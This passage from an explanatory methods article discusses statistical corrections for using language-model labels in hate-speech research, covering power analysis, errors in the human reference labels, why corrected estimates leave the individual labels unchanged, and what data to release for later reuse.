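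These differences don't explain everything. When Baumann and colleagues varied the significance threshold with 1,000 human labels, using the human labels alone still missed the fewest effects at any given rate of false positives. In theory, a correction with a well-chosen weight should have done at least as well. But the theory holds for large samples, and a researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. The unexplained failure on the misinformation data also suggests that corrections don't always behave as the theory predicts.

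A researcher can calculate in advance how many human labels a study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this, and warns that treating model labels as correct makes a planned study look more sensitive than it is. To detect the gap between 10% and 20%, for example, a researcher needs about 130 human labels per forum with A's labels and the best weights, instead of the 200 calculated earlier. If the budget covers only 50 per forum, no correction will give the study enough power to detect that gap.

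### Errors in the human labels

Every correction treats the human labels as the truth. Suppose 10% of comments are hateful and each person labelling the sample mislabels 5% of both classes. They will then label 14% of the comments as hateful. A design-based correction will give an answer near 14%, and more human labels will make that answer more precise but no closer to 10%. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) simulated human labels that were 85% to 95% accurate and expected substantial bias from all the existing corrections it compared. Its own method uses two human labels per text. Wang and Li note that correction can't remove systematic errors in the reference labels.

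People who see the model's labels before choosing their own cause a similar problem, because they tend to accept the model's, as the crowd workers in the previous section did.

### What correction leaves in the dataset

Correcting the estimate doesn't change the individual labels. After the team corrects A's estimate of the hateful share to about 10%, A's table still has 2,750 comments labelled hateful, and 1,850 of its 10,000 labels are still wrong. A moderator who opens the file sees the same false alarms, and a student classifier trained on it learns the same cut-off of 0.4.

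The corrected values from design-based supervised learning can't be used as labels either. In the sample of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged comments, with A's own label as the prediction, a harmless comment that A flagged gets the value 1 + 11 × (0 − 1) = −10, and a hateful one that A missed gets 29. These values give the right average over thousands of comments but aren't meaningful for a single comment.

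The correction also applies only to the question it was calculated for. A second researcher who uses the same labels to study which comments attract replies, or how hate differs between authors, needs a new correction. That researcher can often reuse the human labels if the first team published them with the model's labels and probabilities and each comment's chance of being sampled. Baumann and colleagues recommend releasing both sets of labels with the analysis code. A later user can't make a correction from a file that contains only the final labels.

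Even with the full record, 500 human labels are too few to correct results reliably for a small topic. If a tenth of the comments are about migrants, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 of them, and perhaps five of those are hateful. A researcher interested in that topic would have to collect more human labels and know each comment's chance of being selected.
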